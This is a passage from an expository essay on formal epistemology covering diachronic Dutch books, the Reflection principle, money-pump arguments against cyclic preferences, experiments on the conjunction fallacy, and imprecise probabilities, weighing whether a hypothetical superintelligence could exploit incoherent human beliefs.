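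The trouble is that sensible people violate Reflection all the time. In an example from the philosopher William Talbott, a woman had spaghetti for dinner last night and is 99 percent sure of it. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and she knows that in a year she will have forgotten this particular dinner and will have a credence of 0.1. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 bet on last night's spaghetti for $0.99 today, buy it back for $0.10 in a year, and make $0.89 whatever she ate. Obeying Reflection would mean doubting her dinner now because she will forget it later, which would be absurd. (In practice, finding a ticket that she once paid $0.99 for would be quite good evidence about the dinner.)

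This can also happen without forgetting. David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people almost certain they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, you shouldn't become confident now that you will be able to fly. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 percent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, calculates that your credence in heads, given that he will convince you of heads, should be 0.95, not 1. By the formula used for Carla, a bookmaker who knew this could take 2.5 cents per dollar staked.

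If these people are reasonable, exposure to a sure loss over time isn't always a sign of irrationality, and the argument for conditionalization looks weaker. Briggs tries to save that argument by separating incoherence from *self-doubt*, which is suspecting oneself of incoherence. Bets against someone who plans to break conditionalization lose in every possible situation, even where the person's beliefs are different, while those against someone who violates Reflection lose only where the person has the beliefs that make the bets look fair. Briggs concludes that people need to obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, though someone who is nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection.

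*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reaches a similar division by dropping the assumption that people are infallible. Someone who conditionalizes but violates Reflection then faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by a different rule still does. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, is more cautious. She argues that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The Dutch book for the probability axioms passes this test and the one for Reflection fails, but she leaves open whether the one for conditionalization passes.

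Avoiding the sure loss can also make a person worse off. Zollman and Dorst describe someone with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain that it did, but if it lands tails, she will stay at 0.5. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.75, and a bookmaker who can see her prices can be sure of taking $0.50 from her. The best remedy is for her to notice that her credence hasn't moved and infer that the coin landed tails. If she can't do that, she could still satisfy Reflection by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads. But she would then know less, and by her own present estimate her decisions would never be better and might be worse.

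By 1995, van Fraassen himself had stopped relying on Dutch books because he thought they brought in an oversimplified theory of decisions. He defended a weaker principle, that your current opinion should lie within the range of opinions you think you might have later. Suppose that in the evening a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain, although his own procedures guarantee that his forecast will be below 20 percent by morning. The evening forecast is plainly flawed, whether or not anyone bets on it.

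### A sure profit from two coherent people

Christensen gave a more radical reply to the argument for Reflection. In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991), he pointed out that a bookmaker can also guarantee a combined loss for two people who disagree. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.7 in some event and Ben has a credence of 0.4. The bookmaker sells Ann a $1 bet on the event for $0.69 and buys the same bet from Ben for $0.41.

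| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +$0.31 | −$0.69 |
| Ben | −$0.59 | +$0.41 |
| Bookmaker | +$0.28 | +$0.28 |

Ann and Ben can both be coherent. Each expects to gain a cent, and one of them will come out ahead. The bookmaker's sure profit shows that they disagree, but people can disagree without either being irrational, for example if they have seen different evidence. Christensen concluded that a Dutch book against one person over time is no better evidence of irrationality, because it only shows that the person's earlier and later selves disagree.

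Briggs replies that one person's earlier and later selves ought to fit together better than two strangers do, since otherwise nobody could reason or plan. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, also rejects Christensen's conclusion, but for a different reason. He compares all these Dutch books to a fault in a computer system in which one part reports a wrong value and no other part can detect and correct it. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, they can't tell from the disagreement alone who made the mistake, just as one person who adds it up twice and gets different totals can't tell which is wrong. Miller therefore sees no principled reason to treat only Dutch books against beliefs held at a single time as failures of ideal rationality. He adds that such an ideal doesn't tell humans how they ought to think.

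Who loses money probably depends mainly on whether the payments come from one wallet or two. Carla today and Carla tomorrow pay from the same wallet, so she is certain to end up poorer. Ann and Ben have separate wallets, so neither faces a sure loss. If they were married and shared a bank account, the account would lose $0.28 whatever happened, even though neither had made a mistake by their own standards.

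The bookmaker also profits because Ann and Ben don't trade with each other. If Ann bought the bet directly from Ben for $0.55, each would expect to gain $0.15 and no money would leave the pair. The middleman leaves them an expected cent each and keeps the rest of the $0.30 gap between their credences. (Traders in prediction markets look for similar gaps between prices.)

Making everyone coherent would not close that gap. A thousand people with Ann's opinion and a thousand with Ben's would together lose $280 to a middleman on $1 bets, even if they all obeyed the axioms and conditionalized perfectly. Teaching them probability theory would help only if it also brought their opinions closer together. A superintelligence that could reach both groups before they found each other might make a great deal of money this way, but premise 5 excludes these profits because the people who lost the money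 need not have been incoherent.

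## Money pumps and cyclic preferences

A Dutch book exploits a person's credences and a money pump exploits their preferences, so someone can be vulnerable to one and not the other. Anna, whose prices for bets on the weather are incoherent, might still rank every fruit, job and holiday consistently. The man with the circular taste in fruit might have coherent credences, but they wouldn't protect him from a money pump, because he always knows which fruit he is getting.

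Writers do not always distinguish money pumps from Dutch books. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, counts Dutch books as money pumps for credences. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) uses "money pump" for a kind of probability distribution, whose existence translates easily into a Dutch book. The difference matters for the exploitation argument because its first premise is about beliefs. A superintelligence that profited from people's circular preferences would not be exploiting their violations of the probability axioms.

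### The dean and the three contracts

In Gustafsson's main example, set in 1955, a candidate we can call Nora has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The dean could also give her an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). When two jobs differ by only $500, Nora chooses by rank, so she prefers A to B and B to C. When they differ by $1,000, she chooses by pay, so she prefers C to A. The dean knows this and charges her $20 for each change of contract.

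| Swap | Why Nora accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | $1,000 more pay | $20 |
| C for B | Higher rank for $500 less | $40 |
| B for A | Higher rank for $500 less | $60 |

Nora has contract A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer her contract C. Another 82 rounds would bring her total loss to $4,980, nearly a full year's salary.

Preferences like hers can arise from comparisons that look reasonable, and Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* collects several examples. Walking across a lawn instead of around it saves a little time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. But after enough crossings, the lawn is so damaged that people would rather nobody had ever crossed it. Rabinowicz also considers someone who compares options in a hundred respects and prefers whichever option wins in most of them. A hundred options can then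 form a cycle in which each one beats its predecessor in ninety-nine of the hundred respects.

### Looking ahead

Nora treats each of the dean's offers as if it were the last. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this assumption, and Gustafsson agrees that the standard pump isn't very convincing. He thinks a pump is convincing only if the victim knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. But a person who knows what is coming can plan for it, as the philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986.

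The usual method is *backward induction*. You work out what you would do at the last choice, take that as given when you consider the choice before it, and continue back to the start. Suppose Nora knows that the dean will make at most three offers and stop as soon as she refuses one.

1. At the third offer, she would hold contract B. She would pay another $20 for A, because she prefers A.
2. At the second offer, she would hold C and have spent $20. If she accepted, she would go on to accept the third offer too, and end up with A and $60 spent. She prefers C, so she would refuse.
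3. At the first offer, accepting therefore gets her C for $20, and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C by more than $20, so she accepts.

She ends up with a job she prefers to the one she started with, and she was happy to pay the dean's price for it.

Nora might make a plan without predicting whether she will keep to it. Gustafsson calls this *naive choice* and shows that it still leaves her open to the pump. For example, she might plan to accept two offers and stop at B, but once she has B, the dean offers her A for another $20, and she prefers that to keeping B.

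### A pump for people who look ahead

Many philosophers concluded that foresight defeats the money pump, and Rabinowicz argued this himself in 1995. Two years later he found a pump that works despite foresight. This time the dean will make exactly three offers, repeating any that Nora refuses. To simplify the sums, suppose that only the swap from B to A costs money, at $20.

Nora would accept the last offer whatever it was, because each swap gives her something she prefers. She can then work out where each choice at the second offer would lead.

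| Contract held at the second offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (she accepted the first offer) | A, less $20 | B | Accept |
| A (she refused the first offer) | B | C | Accept |

So accepting the first offer leads to A minus $20, and refusing it leads to B. Nora prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. She accepts all three offers and pays $20 for the contract she already had, even though she foresaw every step.

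The weak point is what Nora expects of herself after a mistake. Suppose she thinks that if she accepted the first offer, she would then turn down the other two and be left with C. Refusing the first offer would get her B, which she prefers to C, so she refuses and the dean makes nothing. Turning down the later offers would be irrational, but on this view accepting the first offer was already a mistake, and she is only predicting that it would lead to others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, accept that a person needn't trust their own rationality after an irrational choice, because irrationality might become a habit. They designed a new pump that doesn't require such trust.

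In this *upfront pump*, the dean makes his offers in a different order, and the meeting ends as soon as Nora accepts one.

1. She can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

At the third offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less $20 and B, so she pays the $20. She could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, but she knows that if she refused the first, she would accept the second and end up with B.

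Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can now argue from the weaker assumption that Nora stays rational, and expects to, as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both of the first two offers. She would then take C at the third when she could have had B, so refusing the second offer would not be rational. Now suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. She would then take B when she could have had A less $20, which she prefers, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either. Gustafsson's *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (2024) sets out the same scheme but calls it a "wealth pump", because "money" has two syllables.

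The objection that a victim will notice what is going on and stop is much weaker against the upfront pump than against the standard one, because Nora makes a single payment and the meeting is over. She never goes round the cycle, so she has no run of losses to learn from. The payment can also be large. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer list of offers in which the victim pays just over $1,000,000 at the first one. It works on someone who would always pay one cent more for the option they prefer, however much the options already cost. Each offer adds a cent to the price, so the list needs about a hundred million offers. If Nora would always pay $20 more instead of a cent, she could lose $4,980 at once with a list of 249 offers.

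For the exploitation argument, this means that a victim who accepts only once can still suffer a serious loss.

### What the upfront pump assumes

Nora must know the whole list of offers and believe that the dean will stick to it. But if she refuses to pay the $20, he can't make any money from his other two offers, and giving her B instead of A would cost the university $500 a year. If she expects him to drop those offers, she can refuse the first one and keep A for free. She also has less reason to pay if she suspects that he will return tomorrow with the same list. The dean therefore needs a reputation for doing what he says even when it loses money, or some way to bind himself to the offers.

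The dean can't solve this problem by keeping the list of offers secret, since Nora has no reason to pay to avoid offers she doesn't know about. If he kept it secret, he could still use the standard pump on someone who takes each offer as it comes. But that person would lose money partly because the dean knew which offers were coming and they didn't. Premise 5 of the exploitation argument excludes losses due to an information advantage.

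Nora's preferences also have to stay the same throughout, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that they do. This is a demanding assumption in the long versions, where she would have to keep paying $20 for a better title even when she had almost nothing left to live on.

Tom Dougherty designed a pump in 2014 that requires no predictions. Suppose the man with the fruit has one apple, one banana and one cherry. A trader offers him a cherry for an apple, then a banana for a cherry, and then an apple for a banana plus a cent. He prefers the basket each swap gives him, whatever he does about the other swaps, but if he makes all three he has the same basket and one cent less. The pump only works with goods that people can hold several of, and only if his liking for another apple doesn't depend on how many he has. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that it assumes each choice has no effect on the later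 ones, which they find questionable.

These practical difficulties don't trouble Gustafsson, who says he is defending money-pump arguments, not money pumps as working schemes. He holds that if a set of preferences would force someone to pay for nothing in *some* possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the bad one is and however small the payment. Rabinowicz accepts that people with cyclic preferences can lose money even if they look ahead, but he doubts that this shows their preferences are irrational. The exploitation argument depends on whether such a situation could really occur and whether the loss would be large, not on whether the preferences are irrational. Gustafsson's defence is not meant to show that the situation is realistic or the loss large.

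### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that people can avoid money pumps through *resolute choice*. A resolute person adopts a plan and carries it out, even when they would have chosen differently without it. Nora could decide before the meeting to refuse all three offers, then follow that plan and keep A.

At the third offer, Nora holds A and the dean offers her C, which she prefers. Gustafsson argues that if this preference already takes account of everything she cares about, refusing means choosing what she likes less. She had a good reason to adopt the plan at the start, but she would now do better to break it. She could instead make herself unable to accept, like Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Gustafsson replies that the original problem doesn't include this option, and that we can always imagine a version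 in which using it isn't worth it. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, but a real exploiter would need a way to stop Nora from leaving the room.

His reply to McClennen relies on what he calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what you can still reach from there. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this principle on the grounds that in some problems people succeed only by choosing as if for all the branches of the tree at once. Contracts give a more ordinary reason to value resoluteness. In a model from *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), one party decides whether to accept a contract, and the other then chooses whether to honour it. A second party who treats their plan to comply as binding can secure the gains from the deal, which they would lose if the first party expected exploitation and refused.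 This doesn't hold for mild forms of cheating, where planning to cheat may still leave them at least as well off as planning to comply.

Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute person, but thinks that rationality applies to actions one at a time and so doesn't require anyone to be resolute. He adds that resoluteness works best for what he calls benign cycles, in which the person still regards at least one option as worth choosing when all of them are available. In a vicious cycle the person regards none of them as worth choosing when all are available, so it is less clear what the person should plan to do.

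The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggests a similar rule, called *self-regulation*. Under this rule, people avoid, if they can, any choice that might lead to a result they would have rejected if choosing from the full menu. Nora would never have picked A less $20 from a menu that included A, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that his argument for paying still applies to her, and that she is therefore irrational to refuse. Ahmed points out that she still avoids exploitation, which Gustafsson dismisses as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. But Ahmed's point is relevant to whether a superintelligence could take Nora's money.

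### Describing the options differently, or changing one's mind

Nora could also refuse to pay because she dislikes being cheated. She may generally prefer A less $20 to B, yet prefer B to "A less $20, when I could have kept A for free". Gustafsson objects that if people could redescribe their options without limit, any behaviour would count as consistent. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about whether someone has pumped you. Once Nora has lost the chance to keep A for free, that loss is a *sunk cost*, which no later choice can undo.

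In the upfront pump, however, Nora hasn't lost that chance when she decides. Gustafsson replies that she already predicts she would take B at the second offer, so she can't rationally expect to get a free A and should treat the chance as lost. This reply seems less convincing than the rest of his case. The chance is lost only because of what she herself would do next, and a strong enough dislike of being cheated would keep her from paying at all.

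People also seem to care, sensibly, about how they reached an outcome. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. When the coin comes up for Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, even though she could still give it to either child. Gustafsson explains this preference differently. *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who repeatedly pays $1 to travel from one city to another and $1 to come back. This looks like a money pump if the traveller cares only about which city they are in, but they may enjoy the journeys.

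Finally, Nora can change her preferences. When she sees where the cycle leads, she might decide that rank matters more to her than she had thought, and stop preferring C to A. The dean can then no longer profit from her. Gustafsson welcomes this result, writing that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He thinks that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, this confirms that something was wrong with them. Levy (2014) notes in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that the standard objections to money pumps show how someone might escape exploitation while remaining just as irrational. He argues that similar objections also work against a newer pump, designed to avoid them, that doesn't spread its trades over time.

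Philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether these escapes are rational. An exploiter would care only about whether people use them.

### Pumps that can run again

Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of pump in *Money pumping*. A *strong* pump leaves both parties with exactly the assets and lotteries they started with, and no lottery is drawn in the meantime. The dean's standard pump is strong, since Nora ends up with contract A again and the dean has the other two, so he can start another round immediately. A *weak* pump returns the victim to the situation they would have been in without trading, but a lottery may have been drawn along the way.

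For example, Maya has a ticket with a 25 percent chance of winning $3,000. A trader offers to change the prize to an 80 percent chance of $4,000 for a $1 fee. She accepts before the draw because she prefers a 20 percent chance of $4,000 overall to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. But if her ticket wins, she prefers the certain $3,000, so she pays the trader another $1 to change the prize back.

| | Ticket loses | Ticket wins |
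|---|---|---|
| Maya's result without the trader | $0 | $3,000 |
| Maya's result with the trader | −$1 | $2,998 |

Maya violates *independence*, the principle that if you prefer one prize to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second. Armstrong proves that, given some standard assumptions, only people with intransitive preferences, such as Nora, are open to strong pumps. People with transitive preferences are open to weak pumps if and only if they violate independence. He adds that someone like Maya can look ahead and compensate. But Gustafsson describes an upfront pump that works on her too. If her ticket already carried the 80 percent chance of $4,000, she would pay a little before the draw to avoid a later offer of $3,000 that she knows she would accept.

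*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) describes a similar pump that connects preferences with beliefs. It considers people who care whether they know the odds of a bet. Suppose one urn has equal numbers of red and black balls, and another has an unknown mixture of the two. Sam would rather bet on the first urn, whether he is betting on red or on black. No coherent credence about the second urn explains both preferences, because he would have to think red and black each less than 50 percent likely.

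Someone now draws a ball from each urn and will announce whether the colours match. If they match, bets on the same colour from either urn pay the same, so Sam has no reason to prefer the first urn. If they don't match, a bet on red from the second urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the first does, and a bet on black from the second pays exactly when a bet on red from the first does. So if he still preferred the first urn for red after hearing that the colours don't match, he would prefer the second urn for black, because he would be comparing the same two sets of payoffs. For at least one colour, then, he prefers the first urn now but will stop preferring it whichever announcement he hears.

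Suppose the colour is red and Sam holds the bet on the first urn. A trader says that after the announcement he will offer Sam the bet on the second urn plus a cent in exchange for it. Sam knows he would accept, but he dislikes that prospect now, so he pays a cent to prevent the offer. His loss is limited because his preferences contain no cycle. However often the trader came back before the announcement, Sam would never pay more in total than the amount by which he prefers the first bet to the second.

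Weak pumps take people's money slowly. The trader makes an average of $1.25 on each of Maya's tickets, so making $1,000 would take about 800 tickets, and Maya would win around $600,000 from those tickets. A trader who charged more would need fewer tickets, but Maya would stop paying once the price exceeded what her preference was worth to her.

To take a large sum in small steps using the same few goods, an exploiter would need a strong pump, which requires a victim whose preferences stay cyclic even as their money runs out. The long upfront pump could take the same sum in one payment, but only from a victim who expects hundreds or millions of offers that nobody will ever make. Both methods require cyclic preferences, and a superintelligence could not infer that someone has cyclic preferences just because their credences violate the probability axioms.

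## Which human beliefs are not probabilities, and which of them can be exploited

People's beliefs can fail to be probabilities in several ways, and a bookmaker can exploit only some of them. Some people assign definite numbers that are inconsistent with each other, while others have only a rough range or no number at all.

### Definite numbers that clash

The best-known evidence that people's probabilities can contradict each other comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85 percent of the students chose the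 second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable. These students made the same mistake about Linda that Joachim made about Sarah.

The error survived repeated attempts to remove it. When the first option was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent of a new group still rated the second option higher. Doctors made the same error with medical questions. On average, 91 percent of them ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone. Training in statistics helped somewhat. Only 36 percent of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error on one version of the Linda question. In another experiment, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55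 and had had one. About 65 percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group.

Two of the experiments asked students to choose between bets, which is closer to trading than giving an estimate is. In the first, 60 students said which statement about Linda they would bet on to win an imaginary $10, and 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. In the second, researchers rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Each student chose a sequence of colours that would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet 65 percent of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one, as did 62 percent of those who only imagined playing.

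The shorter sequence turns up in about 12.5 percent of such games and the longer one in about 8 percent, so the mistake of choosing the longer one cost a student about $1.10 in average winnings. The experiment wasn't a Dutch book, because the bets were free and no student could lose money. A bookmaker would have to get the students to pay, and could do this by selling a swap. If a student holds a ticket for the shorter sequence and pays ten cents to exchange it for a ticket for the longer one, the student ends up at least ten cents worse off however the die falls, because the old ticket wins whenever the new one does. Someone who prefers the longer sequence would presumably pay something for this swap, but the experiment did not include it.

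Later work found the error easier to reduce. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) asked 361 students the Linda question. Some worked alone, and others could discuss it in pairs or groups of three before answering individually. Some received $4 for the right answer.

| Share who made the error | No reward for the right answer | $4 for the right answer |
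|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Charness and colleagues' conclusion that the error is of no serious concern for economics seems too strong if the worry is a hostile bookmaker. They told the students in the paid groups that there was a correct answer, a hint no bookmaker would give. In the die experiment, students had real money at stake without that hint, and the money made no difference. The effect of conversation is more reassuring, since most people can ask a friend about a bet before they take it.

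### Errors that average out

Some of the incoherence in people's answers may be random. In 2014, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people estimate probabilities by counting examples in memory, and sometimes misread an example. If someone misreads each remembered day with probability *d*, and it rained on a share *p* of those days, their average estimate for rain will be (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*. If *d* is 0.1 and it rained on 20 percent of the days, the average estimates are 0.26 for rain and 0.74 for no rain, which are both wrong but add up to 1.

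Costello and Watts looked for other combinations of estimates in which the noise should cancel. If someone's credences are coherent, their credences in A and in B have the same sum as their credences in "A and B" and in "A or B". The model predicts that this will also hold for people's average estimates, however much individual answers vary. When Costello and Watts asked students about the probabilities of different kinds of weather, the two sums were nearly equal on average.

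Some errors do not cancel, even in this model. With three equally likely outcomes and the same *d*, the average estimate for each is about 0.37, and the three add up to 1.10. Someone who bought bets on all three at those prices would lose ten cents on average for every dollar returned. Random misreading alone also does not easily explain the Linda result. If people misread statements about feminist bank tellers no more often than statements about bank tellers, they would rank the wrong one as more likely at most about half the time, not 85 percent of the time. Costello and Watts therefore allow for more noise in judgments about combined events. Tversky and Kahneman found that almost everyone answered correctly when the description of Linda said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, which suggests that the details of her life bias people's judgments in a particular direction.

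This matters to a bookmaker, who has to know whether to buy or sell. Suppose Ruth will buy or sell $1 bets on rain and on no rain for $0.55 each on Monday and $0.45 each on Tuesday.

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's price for each bet | $0.55 | $0.45 |
| Profit from always selling her both bets | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Profit from seeing her prices first, then selling or buying both | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

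Ruth's average prices are coherent, so a bookmaker who decides in advance to sell her both bets every day makes nothing in the long run, but one who sees her prices before choosing makes ten cents a day. To exploit an error, a bookmaker must know its direction beforehand or observe it and complete the trades before it changes. If Ruth buys the bet on rain and then changes her price for the other bet, the bookmaker is left with an ordinary gamble on the weather. A mistake like the one about Linda would be more useful to a bookmaker, because most people make it in the same direction.

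### Ranges of probability

Leo has no exact credence that a new bridge will open on time. He will pay at most $0.30 for a bet that pays $1 if it does, and at most $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. These prices can't be probabilities, because they add up to $0.70 instead of $1. But if a bookmaker sells Leo both bets at these prices, Leo pays $0.70 and gets back $1 whatever happens, so he gains $0.30.

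The bookmaker would profit by buying both bets from Leo at the same prices, because Leo would receive $0.70 and owe $1. But nothing Leo has agreed to commits him to selling at those prices. The least he will accept for one bet is instead determined by the most he will pay for the other. Selling the bet that the bridge will be on time for $0.60 has the same results as buying the bet that it will be late for $0.40, since either way Leo gains $0.60 if the bridge is late and loses $0.40 if it isn't.

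| | Most Leo will pay | Least Leo will sell for |
|---|---|---|
| Bet that the bridge opens on time | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Bet that it opens late | $0.40 | $0.70 |
| Both bets, which return $1 | $0.70 | $1.30 |

The difference between the two columns is his *price gap*, which is $0.30 for each bet. At these prices, a bookmaker loses $0.30 by either selling him both bets or buying both from him.

The earlier sections followed the usual Dutch book argument in assuming that there is no such gap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains, de Finetti in effect required anyone who would not buy a bet at some price to be happy to sell it at that price. The statistician Cedric Smith questioned this requirement in 1961, and Peter Walley built a large theory without it in 1991. One minimum standard in the theory is *avoiding sure loss*, which in Quaeghebeur's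 introduction to the subject means never accepting a deal that loses in every outcome. Under another rule, any two acceptable deals must also be acceptable together, so the standard applies to whole sets of bets. Leo's two buying prices may add up to less than $1, but not to more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a range of credences as a committee whose members each have a complete set of coherent credences. Leo's committee members have credences between 0.3 and 0.6 that the bridge will open on time. He makes a trade only if every member considers it fair or favourable. This protects him from any Dutch book made of finitely many bets, because all his trades are fair or favourable by any one member's coherent credences, and the second section explained why a set of such trades can't lose in every outcome.

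A gap between buying and selling prices is not always enough to prevent exploitation. Suppose Joachim widens his credence that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist from 0.6 to the range 0.55 to 0.65, and his credence that she is an astrophysicist from 0.3 to the range 0.25 to 0.35. A bookmaker can still sell him the first bet for $0.55 and buy the second from him for $0.35, so he loses at least $0.20, down from $0.30. Joachim will refuse every pair of prices that guarantees a loss on these two bets only when the bottom of the first range is no higher than the top of the second, as with 0.45 to 0.75 and 0.15 to 0.45.

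Tversky and Kahneman note that the rule their students broke also holds for ranges, so vague beliefs don't justify the mistake about Linda. But breaking the rule doesn't always allow a Dutch book. Suppose someone will pay $0.50 for a bet that Linda is a feminist bank teller. They will pay only $0.40 for a bet that she is a bank teller, and would sell that bet for no less than $0.70. They ought to pay at least $0.50 for the second bet, because it pays whenever the first one does. But a bookmaker can't use this mistake to guarantee a profit, because selling them the first bet for $0.50 and buying the second from them for $0.70 starts with a loss of $0.20. The mistake only makes them turn down some good offers.

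Suspicion of the person offering a bet is also an ordinary reason to have a price gap. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* treats the gap as a measure of how adversarial that person is. If Leo suspects that someone is offering him a bet because they know something about the bridge, he should lower his buying price and raise his selling price.

### Two bets that nobody should refuse together

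Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person's credences would never be ranges. He begins with a case in which a range seems right. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. Suppose your credence is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance.

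| | Toothpaste | Something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

Depending on which credence in the range you use, bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 on average, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. It seems reasonable to refuse either bet, but if you refuse both, you give up a guaranteed $5. The blog post *Combining Bets* (2008) used the same numbers to show that two refusals can each be rational when refusing both is not. Someone with an exact credence never has this problem, because bet A is favourable if the credence is below 0.6 and bet B is favourable if it is above 0.4, so at least one of them always is.

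Elga considers several rules that might stop a person whose credence is a range from refusing both bets. You could bet as if your credence were 0.45, the midpoint, but that sets an exact price for each bet, which seems just as arbitrary as an exact credence. Refusing bet A could narrow your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that you would then accept bet B, but you would be changing your mind about the bag without learning anything about it. You could also refuse A with a plan to accept B. Elga replies that if you care only about money, refusing A doesn't change what you can win or lose on B, so it can't oblige you to accept B. Some theorists, including Walley, have rules that allow you to refuse both. Elga finds this absurd but says he has no further argument against it.

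Several philosophers have replied that he overlooks what people can do by thinking ahead. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, examines a rule called *maximin*, under which you choose the option whose worst average result across your range is best. He proves that people who follow it will take at least one of the bets if they expect to remain rational, remember what they did and keep the same range. More permissive rules, which allow any option that some credence in the range supports, can still lead people to refuse both.

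Mahtani (2016) works through the numbers in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If you have accepted A, accepting B gives you a certain $5, while refusing it leaves you with A alone, which is worth −$5 at worst, so you will accept B. If you have refused A, B alone is worth −$7.50 at worst, so you will refuse it too. Your decision about A is therefore a choice between both bets and neither, and under maximin you will take both.

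Mahtani doesn't think this is an adequate defense of ranges, because it requires people to predict their own choices. Suppose your credence that it will rain at midday in London on some distant New Year's Day is a range from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers you a $1 bet on it for $0.45. You might well decide on a whim, and decide differently if they asked again five minutes later. She regards this instability as typical of people who have no exact credence. If she is right, they often can't tell in advance whether they will accept bet B.

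Refusing both of Elga's bets may be irrational, because taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but someone who refuses them doesn't pay anything. Anyone who offered the pair would lose $5 each time somebody took both and gain nothing when somebody refused both, so a superintelligence could not use the offer to take money from people who refuse both bets.

Trading on a whim is more dangerous. Leo is safe because he buys only at the bottom of his range and sells only at the top. Suppose instead that he trades at whatever price in his range feels right at the moment. He buys the bet on time for $0.55 at 10:00 and sells it back for $0.35 at 10:05, so he has lost $0.20 for certain. The bookmaker couldn't count on the second trade when making the first, but could keep offering it until Leo felt like accepting.

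Maximin has a smaller weakness. It can recommend Sam's preference for the urn with known odds, which exposed him to a small, limited loss in the previous section.

### Belief functions

*Belief functions*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, can also produce Leo's numbers. They let him leave some of his confidence uncommitted instead of dividing it all between "on time" and "late". Suppose he gives a weight of 0.3 to evidence that the bridge will open on time and 0.4 to evidence that it will be late. He leaves the other 0.3 on "one or the other", because the rest of what he has heard doesn't favour either.

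His *belief* in a proposition is the total weight that supports it outright, which is 0.3 for "on time" and 0.4 for "late". Its *plausibility* is the total weight that doesn't count against it, which is 0.6 for "on time" and 0.7 for "late". His beliefs violate axiom 3 because his belief that the bridge will open either on time or late is 1, but his beliefs in the two outcomes add up to only 0.7.

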